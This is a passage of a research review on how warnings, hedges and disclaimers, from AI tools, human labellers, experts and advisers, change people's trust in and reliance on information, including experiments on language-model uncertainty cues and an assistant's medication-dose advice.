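Horne (2025), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, compared warnings from an AI tool with warnings from human labellers. The data come from May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. Horne recruited 2,215 American adults who regularly used Facebook or Twitter, of whom 2,049 finished the study, and showed each participant eight recent posts, four true and four false. One group saw no warnings. The other groups saw a warning on each false post, from the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool. Participants rated how much they trusted the information in each post and how likely they would be to share it, and Horne converted both answers to a scale from −1 to +1.

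Every labeller reduced trust in the false posts. The average fall was 0.144 for AI, 0.121 for fact-checkers, 0.111 for other users and 0.100 for the platform, which are small changes on a scale two points wide. No difference between labellers was significant after Horne corrected for comparing ten pairs of groups, since with that many comparisons some differences will look significant by chance. Before the correction, AI did significantly better than the platform and other users (for AI against the platform, the p-value rose from 0.010 to 0.096 with the correction).

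The effects on sharing were smaller still. Scores fell by an average of 0.070 for fact-checkers, 0.069 for the platform, 0.064 for AI and 0.044 for other users, though the fall for other users was not significant after the correction. Horne's abstract describes AI as the most effective labeller for sharing too, which these averages do not support. Scores had little room to fall, since without warnings participants averaged −3.26 across the four false posts, where −4 means they were extremely unlikely to share any of them.

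The warnings appeared only on false posts, so all of them were correct. Anyone who knew this should have stopped believing the labelled posts altogether, but participants had no way of knowing it. Their modest response is therefore not clear evidence that they discounted the warnings. About 90% of participants said afterwards that they had seen some labels, although on average they correctly recalled only 60% of the headlines that had carried one.

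Who issued the label mattered much more among people who distrusted the news media. Horne had asked participants beforehand about the ability, goodwill and integrity of news organisations, and scored their trust from −6 to +6. The average was about −1.5. The table, calculated from Horne's regression, shows how much each label lowered total trust in the four false posts (on a scale from −4 to +4) for someone about one standard deviation below or above that average.

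| Labeller | Low trust in news (−4) | Higher trust in news (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Fact-checkers | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Other users | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Platform | 0.07 | 0.62 |

The AI label worked about equally well on people who trusted the news and people who distrusted it, while the human labellers lost most of their effect on those who distrusted it. AI was significantly more effective than every other labeller among participants with scores below zero, but had no advantage among the rest. Horne suggests that people who distrust news organisations may see AI as neutral. Some of their comments fit this, including one participant's remark that "I honestly trust an AI more than mainstream media".

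This is decent evidence that a warning has less effect when its reader distrusts the people behind it. It is weaker evidence about trust in AI, which Horne did not measure. In the regression, the AI label's effect did not depend on trust in the news, but it might have depended heavily on trust in AI. The labeller was also just "an AI tool", with no name and no history with the participant. Someone who has used the same assistant every day for a year can judge it by its past answers, so she might give its warnings more weight than these participants did, or less if she has seen it raise false alarms.

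### A platform that hosts the posts and labels them

The platform's own label may be a closer parallel to the dose case than the AI tool's label. Facebook delivers posts that its users write, and participants who trusted social media companies more also trusted the false posts more. Trust in the platform could therefore raise belief in both the posts and the warning, as trust in an assistant can raise belief in both its content and its warnings.

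Horne measured trust in social media companies on the same −6 to +6 scale. Without labels, the regression gives a total trust in the four false posts of −2.59 for someone who scores −4 and −1.98 for someone who scores 0. With the platform's label, the figures are −2.65 and −2.68. The label lowers trust in the posts by 0.70 for the more trusting person and by 0.06 for the distrustful one, so both end up trusting the posts about equally.

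If assistants worked this way, a devoted user would be no more likely than a wary one to act on an answer after a warning. But people who trusted social media more also responded more strongly to the other three labellers, though the difference was smaller than for the platform, so part of the pattern may reflect general attitudes or the fact that distrustful people started nearer the bottom of the scale. Trusting Facebook to host posts is also a much weaker kind of trust than trusting an assistant to get a dose right. The starting gap here was 0.61 points on an eight-point scale, and a user who is 99% sure of her assistant's answers may start much further than that from a doubter.

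### Why earlier studies ranked AI lower

Horne describes three earlier comparisons that were less favourable to AI. Yaqub and colleagues (2020) found that warnings from fact-checkers did more to deter people from sharing false stories than warnings from the news media, the public or AI, and that AI's warnings were the least effective. Seo, Xiong and Lee (2019) found that people trusted warnings from fact-checkers more than warnings from machines. Jia and colleagues (2022) found that fact-checkers, the public and algorithms were equally good at lowering the perceived accuracy of false information, at least among liberals.

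These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things: willingness to share, trust in the warning itself, and belief in the content. In Horne's data, trust in a post and willingness to share it were only weakly correlated (0.3), so a labeller could easily rank first on one and last on the other. The studies also used different topics, and public experience of AI changed a good deal between 2019 and 2023, although none of the four studies can show that this change affected the rankings.

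In March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Jia and Lee (2024, *Journalistic interventions matter*) asked 1,003 American adults how effective they thought labels from different sources were. On a seven-point scale, fact-checkers averaged 4.24, the news media 4.12, algorithms 4.02 and other users 3.88. The difference between fact-checkers and algorithms was statistically significant but only about a sixth of a standard deviation.

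In the survey, people who relied more on algorithms to find their news also rated algorithmic labels as somewhat more effective. The relationship was weak, but it was in the direction we would expect if trust in a system carried over to its warnings. People who trusted the news media also rated algorithmic labels more highly, whereas in Horne's experiment trust in the news made almost no difference to how well the AI label worked. The survey measured how well people expect labels to work, which can differ greatly from how they respond when they see one.

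### Asking a chatbot to check a post

Horne's participants saw a warning they had not asked for. On X, people can request one by asking the platform's chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true. The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* reports that users frequently do this and then treat Grok's reply as authoritative. This is closer to the case of a trusted assistant than Horne's experiment is, since the labeller has a name and the user has chosen to consult it. The user will also certainly notice the warning, whereas an unrequested one can fail at the first step by going unnoticed.

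She may have little idea how often the chatbot is right. The Debrief cites a 2025 analysis by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, in which an earlier version, Grok 3, gave wrong answers to 94% of questions about identifying news articles. Tracing an article differs from judging whether a claim is true, and newer models may do much better at both. Still, the figure shows that a chatbot can be seen as an authority on a task it mostly fails.

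A labeller's errors matter more when people believe it. In Horne's experiment, every label was correct, so a more persuasive label was always an improvement. An AI labeller would sometimes flag a true post, and Horne warns that labels that are persuasive but wrong could harm readers. Suppose a reader thinks a post is 80% likely to be true and believes the labeller is 6 times as likely to flag a false post as a true one. A mistaken warning would lower her estimate from 80% to 40%. If she believed the labeller was only 1.5 times as likely to flag a false post, her estimate would fall only to 73%. An experiment that uses only correct warnings can't measure the harm that trust does when a warning is wrong.

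### Labels that state where content came from

Platforms also label content as AI-generated, and the European Union's AI Act requires transparency about such content. These labels identify the content's origin. They warn about accuracy only if AI content is wrong more often than the content around it, which readers have to judge for themselves.

An experiment in the *Journal of Science Communication*, described by The Debrief, tested how readers respond to such a label. The researchers used GPT-4 to write short science posts in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo, on topics such as food safety and heart health. Some posts were accurate and others imitated common rumours. The 433 participants rated the credibility of eight posts, with or without a notice above the text saying the content had been "detected as being generated by AI".

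The label made accurate posts less credible and false ones more credible. Participants with negative views of AI distrusted labelled content more in general, but even among them the boost to misinformation did not entirely disappear. GPT-4 had written both the true and the false posts, so the label, like a generic notice, had a likelihood ratio of 1 and could not help participants tell them apart.

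The researchers suggest that people tend to regard machines as objective, so the label gives a rumour some of the authority of data. With accurate posts, they suggest, readers may miss the human expert they would expect to have written a careful explanation. In other words, the label changes who readers think the author is. Someone who assumed a rumour came from an anonymous crank might find it more believable on learning that a computer wrote it, while someone who assumed a good explanation came from a doctor might find it less believable. Both reactions would bring the ratings of true and false posts closer together, as the experiment found.

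The researchers propose adding a separate notice when nobody has independently verified the content. This would tell readers about whether the content was checked, as well as where it came from. But if the notice appeared on every AI-generated post, it would be no better than the original label at helping readers tell true posts from false ones.

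## Experiments on people who qualify their own claims

People who cast doubt on their own claims both make the claim and label it, as an assistant does when it warns about its own answer. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants. They found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation, but worse when that source was credible. These effects would work against each other when a trusted assistant took back a claim.

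It is hard to say which effect would outweigh the other. The whole meta-analysis covers 32 studies, and each comparison splits them into groups. In the retraction experiments described earlier, someone other than the original source usually withdrew the claim, so the finding about self-correction may well rest on only a few studies. The groups may also differ in topic and wording, which could explain part of either effect. Neither effect measures how much credibility matters among sources that correct themselves, which we would need to know for the dose case.

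Self-correction has an advantage because taking back your own claim is usually embarrassing, while a rival who disputes it may have a selfish motive. But taking back a claim goes much further than qualifying it. Someone who fully believes "I may be wrong" should only become less sure of a figure, not drop it as they should after "that figure was wrong." The assistant does have good timing, since its line about the pharmacist comes seconds after the dose, and corrections worked less well after a delay or after people had met the misinformation several times.

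Experts can also lose trust by changing their advice. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) models an expert who advises the public repeatedly as evidence builds up. In the model, citizens distrust advice that never changes because it suggests bias, but they take a revision as a sign that the expert knows little. The dilemma was worse in the paper's experiments than the model had predicted. An assistant that admits doubt from the start may avoid some of this problem, since a later change of answer would be less surprising.

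### Experts who sound unsure

In a well-known paper, *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, Karmarkar and Tormala (2010) reported three experiments on consumer advice, including one with a restaurant recommendation. They varied whether the reviewer was an expert and how certain the reviewer sounded. Experts were more persuasive when they sounded uncertain, while non-experts were more persuasive when they sounded certain. They proposed that people take more interest in what a reviewer says when the reviewer's confidence is unexpected given their expertise.

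Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, repeated the restaurant experiment with 1,018 participants as a Registered Report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data. The incongruity effect did not appear. Certainty made experts more persuasive by 0.28 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.52). At that effect size, a randomly chosen reader of the certain expert would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the uncertain expert about 58% of the time. The gain for non-experts was 0.10 standard deviations and was not statistically significant.

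The replication also tested whether the reviewer's stated reason for being certain or uncertain mattered, and whether readers who dislike ambiguity responded differently. Neither made the expected difference. The results instead fitted the "confidence heuristic", the idea that people treat a speaker's confidence as a sign of competence.

The replication removes most of the direct experimental support that Karmarkar and Tormala's study gave to one argument that a trusted assistant's doubts will backfire. In that argument, an expert's hesitation draws people into the message and leaves them more convinced of it, so "I may be wrong" could make the woman with the painkiller more likely to believe the dose. Even if the original result had held up, it would have been a shaky basis for predictions about assistants, because the effect was supposed to depend on surprise, and a warning that comes with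 most medical answers isn't surprising.

The replication does not rule out the other reasons a warning might fail. A warning could still make the assistant seem more honest, for example, since the replication tested how persuasive a recommendation was and not whether readers found the reviewer honest. An effect of 0.28 also cannot show whether readers discounted the critic's uncertainty, because there is no benchmark for how much that uncertainty *should* change a diner's mind.

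The assistant in the dose case states its figure plainly and then adds the warning. *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, by Teigen and Juanchich, reports nine studies, with 2,784 participants, of how much confidence a plain statement conveys. In the first, two men estimate driving distances. Alfred says that one town is 50 miles away, while Bruno says "I am certain" that another is 50 miles away. 58% of participants chose Alfred as the more confident. Across the studies, people often judged claims of certainty to be less trustworthy than plain statements, perhaps because mentioning certainty suggests that somebody might disagree. A plainly stated dose is therefore already about as strong as a claim can get, and the warning has to counter that impression.

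Teigen and Juanchich also cite van der Bles and colleagues (2020), who found that expressing uncertainty about an estimate in words lowered people's trust in the number but not in its source. This would be close to ideal for an assistant, because the user would become less sure of the dose but would still listen to the assistant, including its advice to call a pharmacist.

Palmeira and Heath (2025) found in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect of reflective thinking disappeared when the situation itself was highly certain. A maximum daily dose is a settled fact that an expert should know, so even a reflective user may not be impressed by an assistant that hesitates over it.

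In research on witnesses that Sah (2013) describes, mistakes damaged a witness's credibility less if the witness had sounded less confident. This suggests that an adviser's credibility in the long run depends on calibration, which means sounding sure when they are likely to be right and unsure when they are not. It also gives an assistant's maker a reason to add warnings apart from protecting the user from a particular error, because a user who discovers a wrong answer will probably forgive it more easily if the assistant had said it might be wrong.

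### When the warning fades faster than the answer

A warning may lose its effect over time if the user remembers the answer but not the warning. Persuasion researchers call it the sleeper effect when a message gains influence over time as its discounting cue loses force. The name comes from research on American soldiers in the Second World War. Hovland and colleagues compared soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film with soldiers who had not, and found a bigger difference in opinion nine weeks after the film than five days after it.

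Hovland and Weiss then looked for the effect by questioning their Yale students again after four weeks. The students could still recall the distrusted names, which Hovland and Weiss had expected them to forget, so the researchers proposed that the link between the name and the article had weakened in memory. Someone might remember reading an article in Pravda, yet not think of Pravda when the subject of submarines came up.

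The original evidence was weak. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, calculated how much agreement with each article rose among students who had seen the distrusted source's name. The four increases ranged from 0.13 to 0.32 standard deviations, and none was clearly different from zero.

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. Three-quarters used written messages and only 8% used audio, and the first delayed test came 18 days later on average. Agreement rose by 0.08 standard deviations both among people who had received a discounting cue and among people who had received no message. It fell by 0.21 among people who had received a message from a credible source. So on average, the advantage of a credible source shrank, but people who received the cue did not come to believe the message more, relative to people who never received the message.

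A real increase appeared only when the message was persuasive by itself and the cue was strong enough to cancel most of its effect at first. The cue also had to come after the message, and people had to be able and motivated to think about what they read. In the studies that met these last two conditions, agreement rose by about 0.25. When the cue came first, there was no reliable increase, however much people knew or cared about the topic. Across 17 experiments, Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988) similarly found that the effect was reliable if people noted the main arguments, then received the cue, then immediately rated how trustworthy the communicator was.

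Pratkanis and colleagues proposed that the message and the cue act like two opposing messages that fade at different rates, with the earlier one lasting longer. The memory data fit this reasonably well. Eleven data sets recorded the percentage of people who could still recall or recognise the cue at the delayed test. It was never above 9% when the cue came last, and it was 8% and 36% in the two data sets where the cue came first.

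An assistant's warning usually comes after the answer and resembles a disclaimer, the type of cue that faded most. Agreement rose by 0.22 when the cue was a disclaimer, a note stating that the message was wrong, and by 0.02 when it was a distrusted source. Timing explains part of this gap, because all the disclaimers came after the message. When people learned of the distrusted source afterwards, agreement rose by 0.09, still less than with disclaimers, though that difference was not quite significant.

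The dose case matches the other conditions less closely. The woman cares about the answer, and the effect was larger for topics that mattered to people (0.26 when the cue came last). But she knows little about pharmacology, and the rise was only 0.05 among people with low or moderate knowledge of the topic. The messages in these studies also averaged about 500 words and contained several arguments, while she gets a single number. A number may be easier to remember than an argument, but none of these experiments tested that.

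A sleeper effect, if there is one here, wouldn't change the dose she takes tonight, but it would matter in a month, when her headache returns and she remembers the limit but not that the assistant was unsure of it. Stating the uncertainty before the limit might prevent this, although readers who expect unreliable information may pay less attention to everything that follows. The assistant could also mention the uncertainty again when she next brings up the drug. Kelman and Hovland (1953) reminded some participants of the distrusted source just before the delayed test. Agreement fell by 0.21 among those participants and rose by 0.11 among the rest, though neither change was statistically reliable by itself.

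Albarracín (2017) extended the idea to trusted sources. People may at first discount a message because its arguments are weak, even though they respect the speaker. If they were paying more attention to the speaker than to the arguments, they could later remember that the speaker was credible but forget that the arguments were weak. A devoted user might similarly remember that the assistant told her the figure but forget that it gave her no reason to believe it.

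### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Advisers often have to disclose that they stand to gain from their advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosure protects the people being advised. Some of the study's 147 students estimated the value of six jars of coins after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Other students acted as advisers, who examined the jars closely and gave the estimators written suggestions.

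The researchers always paid estimators for accuracy. They also paid one group of advisers for accurate estimates, but paid the other two groups more if the estimator guessed too high. In one of the two groups with this conflict of interest, estimators learned of it from a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion. The table gives averages from Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. The jars were actually worth $18.16 on average.

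| | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between the two | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by $4.00. Estimators discounted the suggestions by only about $2.50 more, a change that was not statistically significant, and their errors grew. Cain offers two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. They may exaggerate to make up for the discounting they expect, and they may feel that it is fair to mislead someone who has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both mechanisms in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

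Cain acknowledges that students tended to undervalue the coin jars, a flaw that meant inflated advice sometimes brought estimators closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average estimate was almost exactly right, and the larger errors arose because individual estimates varied widely. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second study, in which 261 people estimated or advised on the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and the advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand.

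This time estimators clearly responded to the disclosure, cutting the suggested prices by an average of $25,609 when they knew about the conflict and $11,216 when they didn't. But advisers who had disclosed the conflict suggested prices $51,562 above their private estimates, compared with $31,351 for those who had not. Estimators removed roughly half of the exaggeration with a disclosure and a bit over a third without one. Even so, they earned less with a disclosure, $0.87 per house instead of $1.37, because the advice was so much worse.

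Users of an AI assistant could also discount its advice too little. But the advisers who exaggerated knew about the disclosure and profited from high estimates, and an assistant that says "I may be wrong" has no comparable reason to exaggerate. An experiment that gave everyone the same advice, with or without a disclosure, would be a better guide to how people respond to warnings.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The burden of disclosure*, found in six experiments that disclosure can also make people feel more pressure to follow advice, even though they trust it less. People felt this pressure because they now knew the adviser would lose something if they refused. The pressure was weaker when a third party made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private.

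Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (*Insinuation Anxiety*, 2018) identified another source of pressure in three medical scenarios and a field experiment with real money. After a disclosure, people worried that rejecting the advice would look like accusing the adviser of bias. People who still followed the advice may therefore have understood and believed the disclosure.

Later work has questioned how general these results are. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy had advisers with a conflict of interest compete for clients in another coin-jar experiment. They agree that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, but suggest that disclosure rules may be unnecessary where advisers have a reputation to protect. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, respond to experiments in which disclosure helped. They argue that those experiments often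 made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose, whereas real advisers are more often biased without knowing it, which clients find harder to allow for. Cain's dissertation also warns against concluding that disclosure generally backfires, since experienced clients such as institutional investors may know how much to discount.

### A disclosed motive and an admitted chance of error

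A conflict of interest raises doubts about an adviser's trustworthiness, while "I may be wrong" concerns expertise. In the retraction experiments described earlier, trustworthiness seemed to matter more, so people might respond more strongly to a disclosed motive than to an admitted chance of error. Disclosing a motive may also win back some trust. Cain cites Mercer (2005), in which managers who disclosed bad news about future earnings gained credibility, at least in the short term. But those managers were volunteering something damaging, whereas an assistant that adds the same caution to nearly every medical answer gives up very little.

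People who know an adviser's motive can also tell which way the advice is likely to be wrong. An estimator who knows that her adviser profits from high guesses can guess lower. The woman with the painkiller can't correct the dose this way, because the figure could be too high or too low. If she halves it to be safe, she may still have a headache, and if it was ten times too high, half of it is still dangerous, so she can only trust the figure less and check it.

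But knowing the direction may help less than it should. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, he and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. They told one group that whoever provided the suggestions wanted them to answer too high, and another that this person wanted them to answer too low. They told a third group that the suggestions were random, and the rest only that the person "may have been trying to get you to answer one way or another".

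Students who saw high suggestions gave estimates about 0.7 standard deviations higher than those who saw low ones, and which statement they had received made no significant difference. This is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have seen, even when they know it is unreliable. Every student got some warning, so the experiment shows only that specific warnings did no better than boilerplate, not that warnings are useless. Students could win money for accuracy, but they had no way to look anything up. Anchoring would matter much less to someone who calls a pharmacist and gets the right number.

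The social pressures also differ. A patient who seeks a second opinion after her doctor discloses a payment from a drug company may feel that she is accusing him of something. If an assistant suggests checking with a pharmacist, she is following its advice when she checks, and it loses no commission.

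## Experiments on AI warnings about the AI's own answers

People rely less on an AI system's written answers when some of the answers open with "I'm not sure, but...". A disclaimer on every answer has a weaker effect, and it may help mainly when users can check the answer by rereading it. It is much less clear whether trust in the system strengthens or weakens a warning, because participants in most experiments reported their trust only at the end.

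### Hedges on particular answers

Readers are poor at spotting a language model's weak answers without help. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants read models' explanations and judged how likely the answers were to be correct. On multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' internal confidence matched their accuracy much better than the participants' confidence did. A model could therefore give useful warnings about specific answers by putting its internal confidence into words.

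Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of such wording in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. They asked 404 American adults eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople could not answer from memory, and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from "AI system A", a fictional search engine whose answers were lightly edited replies from Microsoft's Copilot. They chose the questions so that half of these answers were wrong. One group saw only plain answers. In the other two groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like...").

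| | No AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Correct overall | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |

First-person hedges lowered agreement by 6 points and raised accuracy by 9. They also lowered average confidence in the AI's answers from 3.95 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, none of them statistically significant.

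The gain came from questions that the AI got wrong. Even on those questions, people who saw first-person hedges did much worse than people without the AI. One likely reason is that the AI's answers replaced people's own research. About 93% of people without the AI searched the web, compared with 19% of those who saw plain answers.

The researchers attached the hedges at random, so a hedge was as likely on a right answer as on a wrong one (a likelihood ratio of 1). The hedges could therefore help only by making people warier of the AI in general. That wariness helped because this AI was right only half the time. When the AI was wrong, people in the impersonal group were correct 48.0% of the time with a hedge and 32.8% without one. When it was right, they were correct 83.1% of the time with a hedge and 94.8% without one.

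If the AI had been right nine times out of ten and people had reacted in the same way, they would have been correct on about 80% of the hedged questions and 89% of the others. Even a hedge with the ratio of 6 from the earlier example, which leaves 60% of hedged answers correct, would leave people's accuracy about the same (69% against 70%), because it would turn them away from right answers nearly as often as wrong ones. Random hedges also cannot show whether people discount a warning.

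The first-person wording ("I'm not sure") may have made people doubt the system, while the impersonal wording ("it's not clear") made them doubt only the answer in front of them. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group were correct 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group and 33.0% in the group that saw only plain answers. Participants' own explanations fit this interpretation. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the uncertainty to the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group, where people more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. Each of these comparisons uses only part of the data, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

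The hedge replaced the "Yes" or "No" that would otherwise have opened the answer, so participants, unlike the woman with the painkiller, never saw a flat statement first. A warning that follows a flat statement may well have less effect.

Hedges also prompted some checking. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Clicks on the AI's own links did not increase. But over the whole task, neither hedged group searched significantly more than the group given only unhedged answers, so hedges may partly have shifted searches from one question to another.

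Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026), in *Keeping Agents Honest*, argue that cues such as "I'm not sure..." motivate users to verify what an AI tells them. They studied verification in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. Verifying improved the user experience, but people who checked an answer through the AI's own explanation reported lower trust and reliance than people who checked its sources. A hedge's effect on trust may therefore depend on how the user then checks the answer. Calling a pharmacist is a third kind of check, because it gives the user evidence the assistant did not choose.

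### The same hedge from different assistants

People can take a hedge more seriously when it comes from an assistant that usually sounds sure of itself. In the first experiment in *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people answered geography questions with the help of two AI agents. They saw each question and only the opening words of the agent's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", then chose whether to rely on the hidden answer or look it up later. They won points for relying on a right answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking it up. One agent mixed moderate phrases with confident ones ("I'm certain it's..."), and the other mixed the same moderate phrases with doubtful ones ("It could be...").

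Participants rated the confident agent as more competent (3.35 out of 5, against 2.45), and more of them wanted to work with it again (74% against 40%). But they relied on its moderate phrases about five percentage points less often. The difference was largest for "I'm pretty sure it's...", at up to 20%.

This is some of the best evidence that people take a well-regarded assistant's doubts more seriously, but contrast could explain the result just as well. "Pretty sure" sounds less confident than usual from an agent that is normally certain, and more confident than usual from one that normally says "it could be". The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the agent's usual tone produced both the contrast and, presumably, the higher ratings. The experiment also left out half of the problem by hiding the answers. Unlike the woman with the painkiller, participants never saw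 a plausible number next to the doubt.

If contrast is what matters, a hedge should lose force when an assistant attaches one to nearly every medical answer.

People's general beliefs about AI also affect how they treat a hedge. In another experiment, participants relied on moderate phrases 58.5% of the time for college mathematics and 49.6% of the time for law. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues suggest that people think of AI as a machine that is good at calculation. If so, they apply their trust in older computers to a system that works quite differently.

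### Disclaimers on every answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer that stayed the same whatever the answer. They asked 400 people to solve two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. Participants answered alone, then read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. They earned a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad.

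One group saw a warning at the end of all the advice, written in the assistant's voice. It began "Remember to verify this information" and said the assistant might not know the user's full context. Another group saw coloured highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The table shows how often people followed advice that differed from their first answer. For the jars, following the advice means moving more than halfway towards the AI's number, and "good" advice means advice closer to the truth than the person's own estimate.

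| Task and advice | No warning | Disclaimer | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, good advice | 66% | 71% | 52% |
| LSAT, bad advice | 56% | 44% | 38% |
| Jars, good advice | 80% | 74% | 80% |
| Jars, bad advice | 61% | 53% | 58% |

On the LSAT, the disclaimer reduced the share of bad advice that people followed without reducing the share of good advice. The ratio of the good-advice rate to the bad-advice rate rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). On the jars, it barely changed (1.32 to 1.38) because people followed less of both good and bad advice. Bo and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so the LSAT result could easily be due to chance.

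If the effect is real, the warning probably worked by making people reread the answer. A careful reader can find the flaw in LSAT advice because it contains an argument. There is little to check in an estimate of the beans in a jar when most of them are hidden, or in a medication dose given without an explanation. But the researchers had asked participants not to consult anything else. A warning that sends someone to a pharmacist could help even if rereading the answer doesn't.

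Unlike the disclaimer, the highlighting varied with the answer, so it could in principle have told people more. On the LSAT, it clearly reduced reliance on bad advice, but reliance on good advice fell by almost as much, although that second drop was not statistically significant. One problem is that a word's probability reflects how predictable the wording is, and a model can phrase a true statement in an unusual way. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes from earlier studies that some kinds of uncertainty information help people rely on AI appropriately and others do not. Its own research found that people also respond to inconsistencies in an AI's explanation, which can act as an unintended warning.

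Bo and colleagues also cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on incorrect guidance from a language model. They suspect that fixed disclaimers work best on new users and in short or occasional sessions, such as those with a tutoring chatbot. If so, their own experiment, which took about ten minutes, was a favourable setting for a disclaimer.

More detail can make a general warning stronger. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 American adults the same five ChatGPT conversations about health topics such as diabetes and arthritis. A control group saw only the usual notice, "AI can make mistakes", at the bottom of the chat window. The other groups first read a series of cards. Most cards described a risk of language models, gave an example from a health conversation and explained what was wrong with the AI's reply.

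People who had read the cards trusted AI less for health information afterwards (2.73 out of 5, against 3.13). Cards about the risks of using AI for health lowered trust more than cards about AI's risks in general, even though both sets used health examples. Adding an explanation of how language models produce such errors made no clear difference.

The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. In their comments, participants often said they would verify important information but rarely said what they would verify or how. The pharmacist line is better than the cards in this respect because it at least names someone to ask.

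Unlike ordinary warnings, the cards also made participants wait five seconds, then rate each card's importance and report whether they had already known the information, so nearly everyone must have noticed the cards. Even the control group saw "AI can make mistakes", so the experiment cannot show whether that notice has any effect by itself.

### Whether a warning makes the assistant seem honest

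*The Transparency Trap* suggests, as mentioned earlier, that users may take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, but its evidence for this is thin. In the study, 52 people gave 378 sets of ratings to short paragraphs of advice on finance, medicine and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and the others had one in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top. The evidence about honesty comes from open-ended comments. One participant said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information.

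The ratings add little to this. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion, from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.23 for small print, 3.26 for the banner and 3.40 for bold, and placement had no statistically significant effect. The average was 3.12 even when there was no disclaimer, so participants can't have been rating a disclaimer's influence, and the measure is close to useless for comparing designs. As evidence of "banner blindness", *The Transparency Trap* also cites an average of 3.11 for banners on the AI paragraphs, which is 0.01 below the score for no disclaimer.

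The disclaimer on the AI paragraphs described them as "general information about AI systems", so participants may have thought they were reading an article about AI rather than an assistant's warning about its own answer.

Larger experiments mostly suggest the opposite. Kim and colleagues asked participants at the end to rate the system's ability, goodwill and integrity. The average rating was 3.90 out of 5 with plain answers, 3.86 with first-person hedges and 4.00 with impersonal ones. These differences were not statistically significant. Because the score combines all three qualities, a loss in perceived ability could have masked a gain in perceived honesty. Even if participants did find the hedging system more honest, they were less willing to use it with first-person hedges (2.91) than with plain answers (3.25).

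Participants also explained why they thought the system expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 who saw hedges, 102 understood them as a warning, saying that the system had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. Only a few said the hedges were meant to improve the system's image, such as "to appear more human, encourage confidence, and appear thoughtful", or to avoid liability.

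The disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested is a clearer case because it appeared with all advice. If people had taken it as a sign of honesty, their ratings of the assistant should have risen. Instead, the group that saw no warning gave the advice the highest average ratings for accuracy and helpfulness, though the disclaimer's effect on these ratings was not always significant. The questionnaire did not ask about honesty directly.

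Some users evidently take a warning as a sign of honesty, but none of these experiments shows that warnings raise trust on average. Each experiment was a single session with an unfamiliar system or a fixed set of answers. A reputation for honesty may take longer to build, particularly if users must first learn that the hedged answers were wrong more often.

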